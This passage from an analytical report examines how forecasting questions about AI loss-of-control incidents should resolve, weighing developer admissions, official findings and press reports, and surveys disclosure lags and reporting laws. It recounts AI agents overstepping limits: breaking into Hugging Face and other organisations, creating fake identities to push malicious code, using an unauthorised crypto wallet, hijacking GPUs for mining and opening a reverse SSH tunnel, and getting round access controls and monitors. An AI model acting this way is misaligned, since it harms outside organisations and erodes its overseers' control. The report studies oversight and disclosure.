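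California came closest to an official finding. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September, served a subpoena on September 30 and sued OpenAI on November 16. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that his complaint describes the attack by about 700 agents in some detail. A complaint contains what the state hopes to prove, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that no court had yet ruled on it. Under a strict reading, the official version was therefore still at NO on December 1, 143 days after the agents entered Hugging Face's systems, though a forecaster holding YES could argue that the state's chief law officer had published a conclusion.

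By then, hardly anyone disputed that the event had happened. OpenAI's reply to the lawsuit, quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, refers to the company's efforts to address "misaligned model activity" and objects to being singled out. In this case, the official trigger mainly measured how quickly public bodies reach conclusions, not whether the facts were in doubt.

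### Anthropic, Google, Meta and a government tester

Anthropic was the next company to disclose break-ins. On July 30, it reported that it had reviewed 141,006 past test runs and traced break-ins at three organisations to six runs in which its AI model, Claude, had reached the real internet. The earliest case dated from April, so the public learned of it 91 to 120 days later. Anadolu Agency covered the disclosure by July 31 in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

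Anthropic's disclosure might not have settled the hypothetical question, which opened on July 1 and counts only later events. The April breach came too early, and a resolver would need the date of each of the other incidents. A question with no opening date could have resolved YES on any of the incidents. With a June 30 deadline, though, that question would have wrongly resolved NO under all three triggers, because Anthropic published its review a month later.

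Whether Claude exceeded its limits could also be disputed, with both sides quoting the same Anthropic statement. According to IST, the instructions told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access and set no boundaries on what it could enter. A misconfigured test environment had left the connection open, and Anthropic described the incident as a misunderstanding between itself and an outside testing partner. Someone arguing for NO would say that people had put the limits in the wrong place and the model had stayed within its instructions. Someone arguing for YES would say that the three organisations had authorised nothing, and that in one run Claude noted its next step would be a real attack if the internet were real, then decided the setting was staged and carried on.

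The June incident involving OpenAI's agent on the website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, shows how an admission can fall outside a trigger. The Australian government reportedly learned of it on September 10, between 72 and 101 days later. A private message to a government is a kind of acknowledgment, but it can't resolve a question that requires a public statement. IBTimes UK reports that California's complaint alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June. In October, an OpenAI spokesman said the company had notified affected organisations, but such a general remark would be weak evidence for a resolver who needed an acknowledgment of this particular incident.

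Google confirmed intrusions by its Gemini models after The Wall Street Journal had reported them. This is the only incident in the set where credible reporting clearly came before the developer's acknowledgment, and so the only one where the reporting trigger would have settled the forecast earlier. Either trigger can lead to the other. OpenAI's statement led to the coverage of the Hugging Face intrusion, while the Journal's coverage seems to have prompted Google's statement. If Google had declined to comment, a question that required the developer's acknowledgment would have stayed at NO, while one that accepted credible reporting would have resolved YES.

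Meta admitted to an incident of its own in August, which would satisfy the developer trigger from that month. Public bodies have published little on either company. According to Punto Informatico, Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for digital technologies, mentioned incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta in a speech to the EU's expert panel on October 9. Forecasters could disagree about whether this counts as official confirmation, because she mentioned the incidents only in passing and the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic what had happened.

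The UK AI Security Institute's report of August 4 is the only clear YES under an official trigger. The institute had been running agents built on other companies' models and had allowed them internet access. IST counts 17 unsanctioned actions in the report, 15 by an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by one running GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent invented online identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer saw through it and refused.

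The institute could readily publish a finding because it ran the agents and held the logs, so its report is weak evidence of how fast a public body would reach a conclusion about someone else's system. The developer trigger is harder to apply because the institute isn't a company. If that trigger requires a statement from "the company that built or ran the system", the incident would resolve NO unless Anthropic or OpenAI, which built the models, also commented.

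### Incidents that never became public

All of these cases were disclosed. Replaying them can therefore show how late each trigger fired and where its wording was hard to apply to the facts, but not what share of real events the triggers would miss, because undisclosed events cannot be included.

There are signs that a large share of incidents was never made public. According to Xinhua, California's complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If those figures are right, the public had heard of about a third at most. IBTimes UK cautions that the company itself reported these cases and that they are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial. In the complaint, as quoted in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered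 Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta says the true extent of OpenAI's violations is unknown because of its lack of transparency. The problem is probably not confined to OpenAI, since The Decoder reported in July that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

Dividing 27 by 80 does not give the sensitivity of the developer trigger, meaning the chance that it fires by the deadline when the event has occurred. The 80 are incidents that OpenAI noticed, so the full number could be higher. The 27 were public by the time of the lawsuit, after months of pressure, and fewer would have been public at an earlier deadline. An unreported incident also doesn't always lead to a wrong resolution. A question that asks whether any such event will occur needs only one public case, so the other 53 or more don't matter. They would matter for a question about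 how many incidents occur, or about a short period in which every incident stayed private.

The table below probably also understates typical lags, because it omits incidents that are still secret. An incident from July that was still secret in December already had a lag of more than four months, longer than most of those in the table. The Hugging Face lags may be especially short, because the victim was an AI company that used AI to defend itself. IST suggests that this made the attack easier to detect, and that organisations with weaker defences could have suffered more damage.

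### Lags and resolutions

Each incident in the table is a separate question about whether it was a loss of control. The questions have no opening date and close on December 1, 2026. Each date is the day the trigger fired, and the number in brackets is how many days had passed since the event. That number is a range where only the month of the event is public.

| Incident | Event | First public account | Developer acknowledgment | Official finding | Credible reporting |
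|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | July 11–13 | Hugging Face, July 16 (5) | YES, July 21 (10) | NO (143 and counting) | YES, July 21 (10) |
| OpenAI agents online without permission in training | By May 26 | OpenAI, August 5 (71) | YES, August 5 (71) | NO (189 and counting) | YES, by August 26 (92) |
| Anthropic's models in three organisations | From April | Anthropic, July 30 (91–120) | YES, July 30 (91–120) | NO | YES, July 31 (92–121) |
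| OpenAI agent on the Medicare website | June | Date unclear | Private notice by September 10 (72–101), which is not enough | Alleged in California's complaint, November 16 | YES, by mid-November |
| Gemini intrusions | Date unclear | The Wall Street Journal | YES, after the Journal's report | NO | YES, before Google's confirmation |
| Meta's incident | Date unclear | Date unclear | YES, August | NO | YES, by the autumn |
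| UK AI Security Institute's test runs | Before August 4 | The institute, August 4 | NO, unless a model's developer also spoke | YES, August 4 | Commentary by August 6 |

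## What does a developer's acknowledgment miss, and when can it mislead?

A company that admits its AI system broke into somebody else's computers usually suffers for it. After OpenAI's disclosures in the summer of 2026, California sued the company and a US senator opened an investigation. The developer also holds the logs, so it can know what happened, and it has little reason to invent an incident that would hurt it. American courts use the same reasoning when they accept some second-hand testimony because the original statement hurt the person who made it. A question that resolves YES only on a developer's acknowledgment should therefore produce few false positives.

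Relying on a developer's acknowledgment could still produce false positives if the company published before anyone had examined the case. In *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for customers who build agents on its models, OpenAI warns that a flag shows only that somebody should review the agent's actions, and that the monitoring can flag legitimate activity. A company that published its alerts without reviewing them would be admitting to some events that never happened.

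False negatives are the larger problem. The developer may not know about the event, may know but say nothing, may speak after the forecast's deadline, or may admit the facts but deny that they amount to a loss of control.

### The developer does not know

By mid-October 2026, OpenAI's public page of misalignment incidents listed 19 cases in which a model ignored instructions or did something its developers had not authorised. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that the company had just added four, all from June, and had not known about three of them until August or September. In one, on June 26, a model under test paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers hadn't given it. OpenAI discovered the payment in September, at least 67 days later. A forecasting question about the incident that relied on OpenAI's acknowledgment and closed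 on August 31 would have resolved NO, however honest OpenAI was.

Automated checks don't reliably catch such behaviour. In another of the four cases, a model got round the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. A second model grading the work marked some of the responses correct and others incorrect. In both cases, the model's written reasoning included doubts about whether to go ahead, which helped to show what had happened. Such evidence may become scarcer. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI found that the written reasoning of Astra, its flagship model, reveals substantially less about potential misbehaviour.

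Staff can also destroy evidence by accident. OpenAI says that in early July its security team rebuilt a failing server, which wiped the message board that agents had improvised there.

Sometimes it isn't clear whose agent was responsible, and a developer can't acknowledge an agent that it doesn't recognise as its own. Transluce, a research lab, found crude and apparently unsuccessful attempts to hack the website of Library and Archives Canada on May 28 and June 9. The Associated Press reports that the lab couldn't confidently link them to OpenAI, which was reviewing the findings.

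Better figures exist on who notices first in ordinary hacking. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) covers the breaches that Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, investigated in 2025. In 52% of them, the victim found the first evidence itself, up from 43% a year earlier. In another 34%, according to press coverage reposted by Fixed Intel, an outsider told the victim. In the remaining 14%, the attackers presumably told the victim, for example through a ransom note. The median time before discovery was nine days when victims found the intruder themselves and 25 days when they heard from outside, according to an article on longform.social.

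These figures suggest that even organisations with a strong interest in noticing an intruder often hear about it from someone else. They are a poor guide to how often an AI developer will notice its own agent misbehaving. A developer can record every command its agent runs, which should make detection easier than finding an unknown intruder. It can expect less help from outside, though. Stolen data turns up for sale and ransomware gangs announce themselves, but an agent that misbehaves inside its developer's own network may leave no trace anywhere else. Mandiant's figures also cover only breaches that somebody eventually found, and they don't show how many victims told the public, so 52% is not an estimate of the chance that a developer will acknowledge an event.

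Kutscher's warning about short log retention does apply to AI developers. Some intruders stay hidden for nearly 400 days, and companies that keep logs for the standard 90 days can't reconstruct how those intruders got in. If Anthropic had kept its test records for only 90 days, its July review might never have found the April break-in.

### The developer knows and says nothing

On September 4, 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective described roughly 17,000 posts that OpenAI's agents had written on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not publicly disclosed the episode. MacDonald (2026), in *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, notes that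 Reuters had run the story that week. A forecast question that required OpenAI's acknowledgment would have resolved NO if it had closed on September 3.

The researchers could reconstruct the episode because the agents had written on a public website that kept its edit history, even for deleted pages. If the agents had used a server inside OpenAI, the company could have stayed silent for much longer.

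Admissions are believable because they can hurt the company, but that also discourages companies from making them. Each lawsuit that follows a disclosure gives other companies a reason to wait. A question that depends on an admission may therefore miss more events as the consequences of disclosure grow, even though a YES remains as reliable as before. Publicity can encourage disclosure. OpenAI set up its incident page after the Hugging Face intrusion and promised a framework for reporting such cases after the wiki story. But Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune that voluntary disclosure "has its limits". Without a legal duty to report, companies choose which incidents to publish, and therefore which questions resolve YES.

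### The developer speaks after the deadline

Manifold Security, a cybersecurity vendor (not the prediction market), keeps a list of publicly reported incidents in which AI agents did harm that their operators hadn't intended. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) reports that the list had 59 incidents on October 30, and that companies took a median of 70 days from the first action to disclose them. If that median holds, an event has at least an even chance of being disclosed before a 90-day question closes only if it happens in the first 20 days. For a question that closes on December 31, it would have to happen by October 22.

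The true median is probably longer, because the ledger, like any list of public incidents, leaves out those that are still secret.

A developer's acknowledgment can also come long after an official finding. On October 23, 80 days after the UK AI Security Institute reported that an Anthropic model had invented fake identities, Anthropic described its own review of the case, according to the Associated Press. A forecast question that required the developer's acknowledgment would have stayed at NO for those 80 days.

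### The developer admits the facts and rejects the label

In mid-December 2025, part of Amazon's cloud service went down for 13 hours. According to GeekWire, the Financial Times cited four people who said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes, and Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon replied in a public post that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It acknowledged the outage, which it described as extremely limited, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool. Amazon did not say in the post whether Kiro had deleted the environment.

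A question that required Amazon to acknowledge an AI failure would resolve NO. A question about whether an agent exceeded its authorised limits would be harder to settle, because "authorised" could refer to the system's permissions or to what the engineers meant to allow. The misconfigured role may have permitted everything Kiro did, but Kiro probably went beyond what the engineers intended. The question writer has to choose between these meanings in advance.

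Press reports can also overreach. After a later Financial Times report on outages at Amazon's online shop, Amazon said that only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools and that that incident's cause was "unrelated to AI". It also said the newspaper had corrected some of its claims.

A similar dispute arose over security tests in 2026, in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google hacked outside systems. Irregular Security, an Israeli company, oversaw the tests. Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* reports that Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed a configuration error and denied that the models had subverted safeguards. The error may well explain how the models reached the internet, but it doesn't explain what they did there. Resolution criteria can avoid much of this argument if they depend on whether the developer admits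 specific conduct, such as entering a system without its owner's permission, and state that the developer's choice of words doesn't matter. In September, for instance, OpenAI applied the label "unexpected or concerning" to a group of cases, including one in which a research model wrote "jailbreak-like instructions" into its own notes, according to Mint's *If AI is getting harder to control*.

Even then, the admitted facts may not be enough to settle the forecast. Manifold Security found that only 24% of the incidents in its ledger came with a full account of the root cause. Without one, a resolver may know that an agent entered a system but not whether somebody had told it to.

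### Which statements should count?

A developer's acknowledgment can take many forms, and the question should say which ones qualify.

| Form | Should it count? | What the resolver should check |
|---|---|---|
| Blog post or incident page | Yes | The date, and whether the company has since edited the text |
| System card (a developer's document on a model's tests and risks) or technical paper | Yes | Whether it describes a real event or a staged test |
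| Spokesperson's confirmation | Yes, if an outlet attributes it to the company | That the source isn't an anonymous insider |
| Testimony | Yes, if the witness speaks for the company | Whether a former employee is giving a personal account |
| Securities filing | Yes, if it describes a past event | Whether it only warns that an event "could" happen |
| Post on social media | Yes from the chief executive; from other staff only if the company confirms it | Whether the author speaks for the company |
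| Private notice to a regulator or victim | No | Whether the company later repeats it in public |

A rule that accepted only blog posts would be too narrow. On October 25, Axios reported that Anthropic's Claude had got past a paywall to reach voter data from the US state of Georgia. Mint quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying the model did this "without being asked to". That statement gives a resolver most of what they need, including the lack of an instruction.

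An employee's post is weaker evidence than a company's statement because the company hasn't admitted anything against its own interest. The employee may also know only part of the story or be in a dispute with the company, so the post is better treated as a lead for reporters. The forecast question should also name the companies whose statements can settle it. If it accepts a statement from anyone who "ran" the system, one from a testing firm such as Irregular might settle it.

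### The ROME paper

A hard case is *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report from a team affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. It introduces ROME, an AI agent for software work. The abstract covers the training system and benchmark scores, but the researchers describe something else in a section on safety training data, around page 15 of more than 30.

Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the team's training servers, including attempts to reach the internal network and patterns typical of cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected misconfigured network rules or an outside attacker. But the alerts kept returning, so the researchers compared their times with the training records and found that they coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. Without being prompted to, the agent had diverted training chips to mining and, in one case,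 opened a reverse SSH tunnel, a connection from inside the network that lets an outside machine get in past the firewall.

This counts as an acknowledgment because it is public, comes from the people who built and ran the system, and states that the agent acted "without any explicit instruction". A technical paper is the normal way for a research team to report what its system did, even if a strict reader could object that researchers don't speak for Alibaba.

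Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) appeared on March 7. The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* dates the paper to December and a revision to January. By the time Axios published, the passage had been public for at least 66 days if it was in the December version, or at least 35 days if the team added it in January.

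Suppose a question about such an acknowledgment had closed on January 31. The correct resolution would have been YES under either version, but a resolver who searched for fifteen minutes on February 1 would probably have found nothing and entered NO. The criteria should count a passage like this from the day it became public and allow the resolution to be corrected if somebody finds the passage later. Requiring an announcement or press coverage would make the question easier to check, but it would resolve a genuine admission like this one as NO.

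The researchers' passage doesn't date the events, so a question that counts only events after a certain day might be impossible to settle from it. Secondary records won't reliably supply the date either. The OECD's *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling* (2026) carries the date March 7, but its explanation of the classification refers to an unrelated wrongful-death lawsuit over a chatbot.

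### When a dramatic account helps the developer

An admission deserves less trust when the developer has something to gain from it. In November 2025, Anthropic announced that a group it named GTG-1002, and believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state, had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations and had got into a handful of them. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

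Anthropic's admission that criminals had misused Claude was embarrassing, but it also advertised how capable Claude was. Anthropic argued that the same abilities made Claude crucial for cyber defence. According to The Stack, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, went further and accused Anthropic of scaring people with "dubious studies" so that regulation would eliminate open-source models.

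Much of the argument over autonomy depends on whether one counts time or decisions. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a human took two to ten minutes to review and approve the results. The human share of the time was at most about 14%. But people chose the targets and approved the move to active exploitation, the use of stolen passwords and the final theft of data. In a shorter post, Anthropic put the number of critical human decisions at perhaps four to six per campaign. People could therefore have directed the attack even if 90% of it was automated.

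Anthropic could see only what the attackers did with Claude. It had to estimate what they did with other tools or by hand, so its percentage depends on a total it couldn't observe.

Outside researchers had little to check. Critics quoted by The Stack complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, traces such as web domains and file fingerprints that help others look for the same attack. SC Media pointed out that Anthropic hadn't explained how it identified the attackers and that no government had publicly corroborated the claim. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), the security specialist Dan Tentler doubted that attackers could get so much more out of the models than everyone else does. None of this shows that Anthropic's figure was wrong. Anthropic also volunteered that Claude had often overstated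 its findings and sometimes made up data, which hurt the company's own story.

Anthropic's post originally described an attack speed of thousands of requests per second. A day later, Anthropic corrected this to thousands of requests in total, "often multiple per second". A forecasting question with a threshold of 1,000 requests per second could have resolved YES on the developer's word before the correction.

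Anthropic (2026) reported in September that AI had executed or orchestrated most of the operations in its latest threat review, while humans still set targets and reviewed the stolen data. This is consistent with the earlier account but comes from the same company, so it isn't independent confirmation.

Anthropic's post on the GTG-1002 campaign described a large cyberattack "without substantial human intervention", and a forecasting question using that phrase might have resolved YES on the post alone. The campaign was not a loss of control, because the people operating Claude Code wanted the attack.

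A dramatic account can also shift blame away from the developer. Higgins (2026) argues in *There are no “rogue” AI agents* that the word "rogue" excuses companies, because OpenAI's agents apparently faced no restriction on entering outside servers. A developer might therefore prefer to describe an uncontrollable machine than to admit that its own settings were careless.

A developer's word is good evidence that its model entered a system without permission. But for claims that make the model look powerful, such as how much it did alone or whether it was the first to do so, a forecast question should also require evidence from a victim or an investigator who has seen the logs.

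## Can an official finding serve as the trigger?

An official finding can serve as a resolution trigger, and a YES based on one will almost always be right. A public authority can check a developer's claims by demanding logs the company would rather withhold, and it has no product to promote. But a finding will usually come after the deadline, if it comes at all. New laws that require companies to report incidents will do little to change this while the reports stay secret.

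### What is and isn't a finding

Public bodies did a lot about the incidents of 2026, and much of it could pass for a finding in a headline.

| Official act | Case from 2026 | What it shows | Should it settle a question about the event? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving a report | Incident reports sent to the EU's AI Office | Somebody filed one | No |
| Requesting information | The European Commission's letters from August | The authority wants to know more | No |
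| Opening an inquiry | The US probe confirmed on September 30 | Officials suspect a breach of the rules they enforce | No |
| Suing | Eight state attorneys general against OpenAI, October | What the states hope to prove | No |
| A minister's statement | Henna Virkkunen in Lisbon, November | What the minister believes | Only if the question says so |
| Publishing a finding | The UK AI Security Institute's report, August | What the authority concluded | Yes |
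| Fining | None under the EU's AI Act by early December | A company broke a rule, perhaps a different one | Only if the decision describes the event |

The receipt of a report is the weakest official trigger, because anyone can submit one. California's reporting system for AI incidents has to accept submissions from the public as well as from developers, so one baseless report could settle a question that resolved when a report was received. A company's own report is better evidence, but the European Commission's position is that reporting a serious incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing, according to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a commentary by the law firm act legal.

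A request for information shows even less about the company that gets it. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that by October 9 the Commission had sent requests to more than 30 AI companies, over possible copyright violations as well as safety. A resolver who took such a letter as confirmation of a loss of control might have entered YES for a company questioned only about copyright.

The first safety requests didn't cover particular incidents either. Virkkunen, the EU commissioner, told reporters in Lisbon that they were about the companies' use of outside testers and their monitoring of models already on sale. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about the incidents on November 6, 118 days after the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. Bloomberg dates the questions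 about the break-ins to October, so even a forecast about the requests themselves could have ended in a dispute over the date.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, began a probe in the summer that became public on September 30 with CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. About two weeks later, the agency confirmed that it had demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the FTC wanted marketing materials and records of security incidents. The FTC might eventually issue an official finding that a company's advertising misled its customers, without ever deciding whether an agent had exceeded its limits.

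An official's statement is harder to classify. In Lisbon, Virkkunen said the Commission knew of several cases in which agents had escaped their test environments, reached other companies' services and caused damage. She also said that it lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. A forecaster holding YES would call her statement official confirmation, but an official who only repeats what newspapers and companies have said adds no new evidence. A question that counts such a statement is in effect relying on the press or the developer.

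Fines have a similar weakness. The Commission can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for inadequate safeguards, even if none of its agents has ever escaped. American agencies often settle cases without the company admitting anything. The resolution criteria should therefore require a published conclusion about what the system did rather than a finding that the company broke the law, because a regulator could describe an escape in detail and still decide that nobody had broken a rule.

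### How the new laws define an incident

A question writer may be tempted to borrow a definition from a statute, since a statutory category comes with a public body to apply it. California's came first. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the text of the law, which the state enacted in September 2025. It applies to developers of "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and requires them to report "critical safety incidents". Four kinds of event qualify:

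- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their alteration or theft, if it results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a "catastrophic risk" that comes to pass;
- loss of control of a frontier model "causing death or bodily injury";
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

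The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. It lists a model "evading the control" of its developer or user as one route to such an incident, but it doesn't define "loss of control."

The Hugging Face intrusion probably would not have qualified. Nobody has reported any injuries or damage close to $1 billion. A forecaster could argue that it fell under the deception category because OpenAI's agents subverted its controls by exchanging messages despite its attempt to keep them apart. She would still have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI and that this materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law did not cover the incident and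 that the law's author, Scott Wiener, called this a mistake.

If a warehouse robot running on a frontier model ignored a command to stop and broke a worker's wrist, that would probably count as a critical safety incident, while about 700 agents breaking into another company's servers would not. Most forecasters asked about AI loss of control would be thinking of something like the server break-in.

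The legislators chose the threshold deliberately. A California Assembly committee analysis records amendments that narrowed some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". That is a defensible choice for an emergency office, which could be overwhelmed by reports of minor glitches, but it excludes most of the events relevant to a forecaster who wants to know whether AI systems slip out of control.

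Other states have copied the definition almost word for word, as in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (originally SB 315). A question that used this definition could resolve NO at the end of 2027 even if there had been many escapes that year.

The definition can also produce a false positive. If a terrorist used a model's advice to build a chemical weapon that killed 60 people, that would be a critical safety incident in all three states, but the model might have done exactly what its user asked. A question about loss of control therefore can't resolve YES simply because a critical safety incident occurred.

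### Who hears about an incident, and when

| Law | Who gets the report | Deadline | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery | Anonymised totals from January 1, 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | Anonymised totals from January 1, 2028 |
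| Illinois SB 315 | The state's emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | Anonymised totals by January 1, 2029 |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | The AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | What officials choose to say |

All three state laws also require a developer to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

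California exempts the reports from its public records law, so a journalist can't get one through a records request. The emergency office or the attorney general may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Each year, the office must summarise the incidents it has reviewed, leaving out company names and anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The first summary is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in its online list of agency reports. The entry has a column for a link to each report, so the public should be able to read the summary.

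Even that total may be incomplete. California can designate a federal rule that is at least as strict as its own, and a developer who follows that rule then counts as complying with the state's. The federal rule doesn't have to require reports to California. New York closed this gap by requiring such developers to send it copies of their federal reports.

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed on July 6, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Both laws take effect on January 1, 2027, and exempt incident reports from public disclosure. If a developer in Illinois reported an incident that happened on January 2, 2027, the public might first learn of it on January 1, 2029, as part of a total count of incidents.

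Illinois also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 and to publish a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days of receiving it. The audit may be more informative than the state's own summary because it must assess the company's internal controls. But the auditor is a private firm, so a question that requires a finding by a public body would have to mention these audits separately to count them.

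Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to inform the AI Office of serious incidents. It is easily confused with Article 73, which covers "high-risk" systems. The Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents applies only to Article 73, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked*.

The timetable for the general-purpose models comes from the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which companies sign voluntarily. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, according to Punto Informatico. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, a signatory sends its initial report within 2 to 15 days, updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The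 report has to cover the timeline, the harm, the chain of events, the model's part in it and the root cause.

A resolver would want these details, but the reports go to the AI Office. Virkkunen confirmed in Lisbon that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents. According to ECO, she didn't say how many reports there were or what was in them.

The deadlines wouldn't have helped forecasters with the best-known case either. OpenAI linked the Hugging Face attack to its own models on July 20 and said so publicly on July 21. Even if the attack had been reportable everywhere and all these laws had been in force, OpenAI would have had until July 22 under the shortest EU deadline, July 23 in New York and Illinois, and August 4 in California.

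### Few false alarms, long delays

An authority has usually seen internal documents and heard the company's reply before it publishes a conclusion, and it may have to defend that conclusion in court. An official finding should therefore produce few false positives, but the same steps make it slow. In early December, almost five months after the Hugging Face intrusion, the Commission still hadn't opened formal proceedings, and a decision would come later.

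The UK AI Security Institute had run the agents in its own tests, but an authority that investigates someone else's system has to ask for the evidence and learns only what the company knows. Virkkunen said the Commission's picture was incomplete partly because the companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing.

An investigation can also end without answering the forecaster's question. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers the incidents, since they happened while the companies were testing their models. A Commission official told reporters that the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Act also has exemptions for research. According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission could instead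 treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

If a court rejected that reading, the Commission might have to drop the case on jurisdiction alone. The question would then resolve NO, even though OpenAI had said its agents broke in. A NO under this trigger is therefore very weak evidence that nothing happened.

### Would mandatory reporting help?

This problem could be temporary. From January 2027, three states and the EU will require developers to report incidents, so authorities should learn of more of them and the official trigger should miss fewer.

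For a mandatory report to make the official trigger fire, the developer has to detect the event, the event has to meet the legal definition, the developer has to report it, and the authority has to publish something that identifies it before the question closes. Suppose the chances of these steps are 80%, 30%, 50% and 10%, each given that the earlier steps have happened. The trigger's sensitivity is then their product, 1.2%. A law that raised the chance of reporting from 50% to 95% would increase sensitivity only to 2.3%. If the authority also published nine incidents in ten, sensitivity would reach about 21%, and if the legal definition also covered 90% of events instead of 30%, about 62%. These inputs are invented, but whatever their values, better reporting can't raise sensitivity much while publication stays rare.

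The threat of a penalty may not make developers report fully. New York and Illinois cap the penalty for a first failure to report at $1 million. Their penalties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the cap is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. But the state's attorney general has to go to court to collect, and a judgment that a company had concealed an incident would itself be an official finding.

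Secret reports could help forecasters indirectly. An authority that holds them can investigate or sue, and the claim that OpenAI had acknowledged more than 80 incidents to investigators became public because California put it in its complaint. A company may also decide to publish an incident once it knows that officials have the details. All three state laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so flatly denying an incident is riskier in the gravest cases. But these pressures would mostly produce statements by companies, which would make the developer's acknowledgment a more sensitive trigger without changing the official one much.

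Published counts would help more. California's first summary could settle whether the state had recorded any critical safety incident. But unless the office breaks the total down by category, a count of three wouldn't show whether any was a loss of control, and nobody could match the incidents to particular companies. A count of zero would be consistent with everything OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026.

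OpenAI has asked California to widen the law. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it wants developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That comes much closer to what happened at Hugging Face, but the passage Engadget quotes is about monitoring and doesn't mention publication. If California extended its reporting duty to such conduct and kept the reports exempt from its records law, the emergency office would learn of a similar incident within 15 days of its discovery, but forecasters who relied on the office would have to wait for the next annual total.

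## How often is credible reporting wrong or silent?

Reporters can publish without a company's consent or a regulator's verdict, so press coverage can resolve a question YES when the other two triggers would leave it at NO. Google confirmed the Gemini intrusions only after The Wall Street Journal had written about them. But nobody has measured how often the press reports a loss of control that never happened, or how often it misses one that did. Few false reports are known, and the most famous was discredited within days. Missed events are probably far more common, though nobody can count them.

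### What "credible source" means

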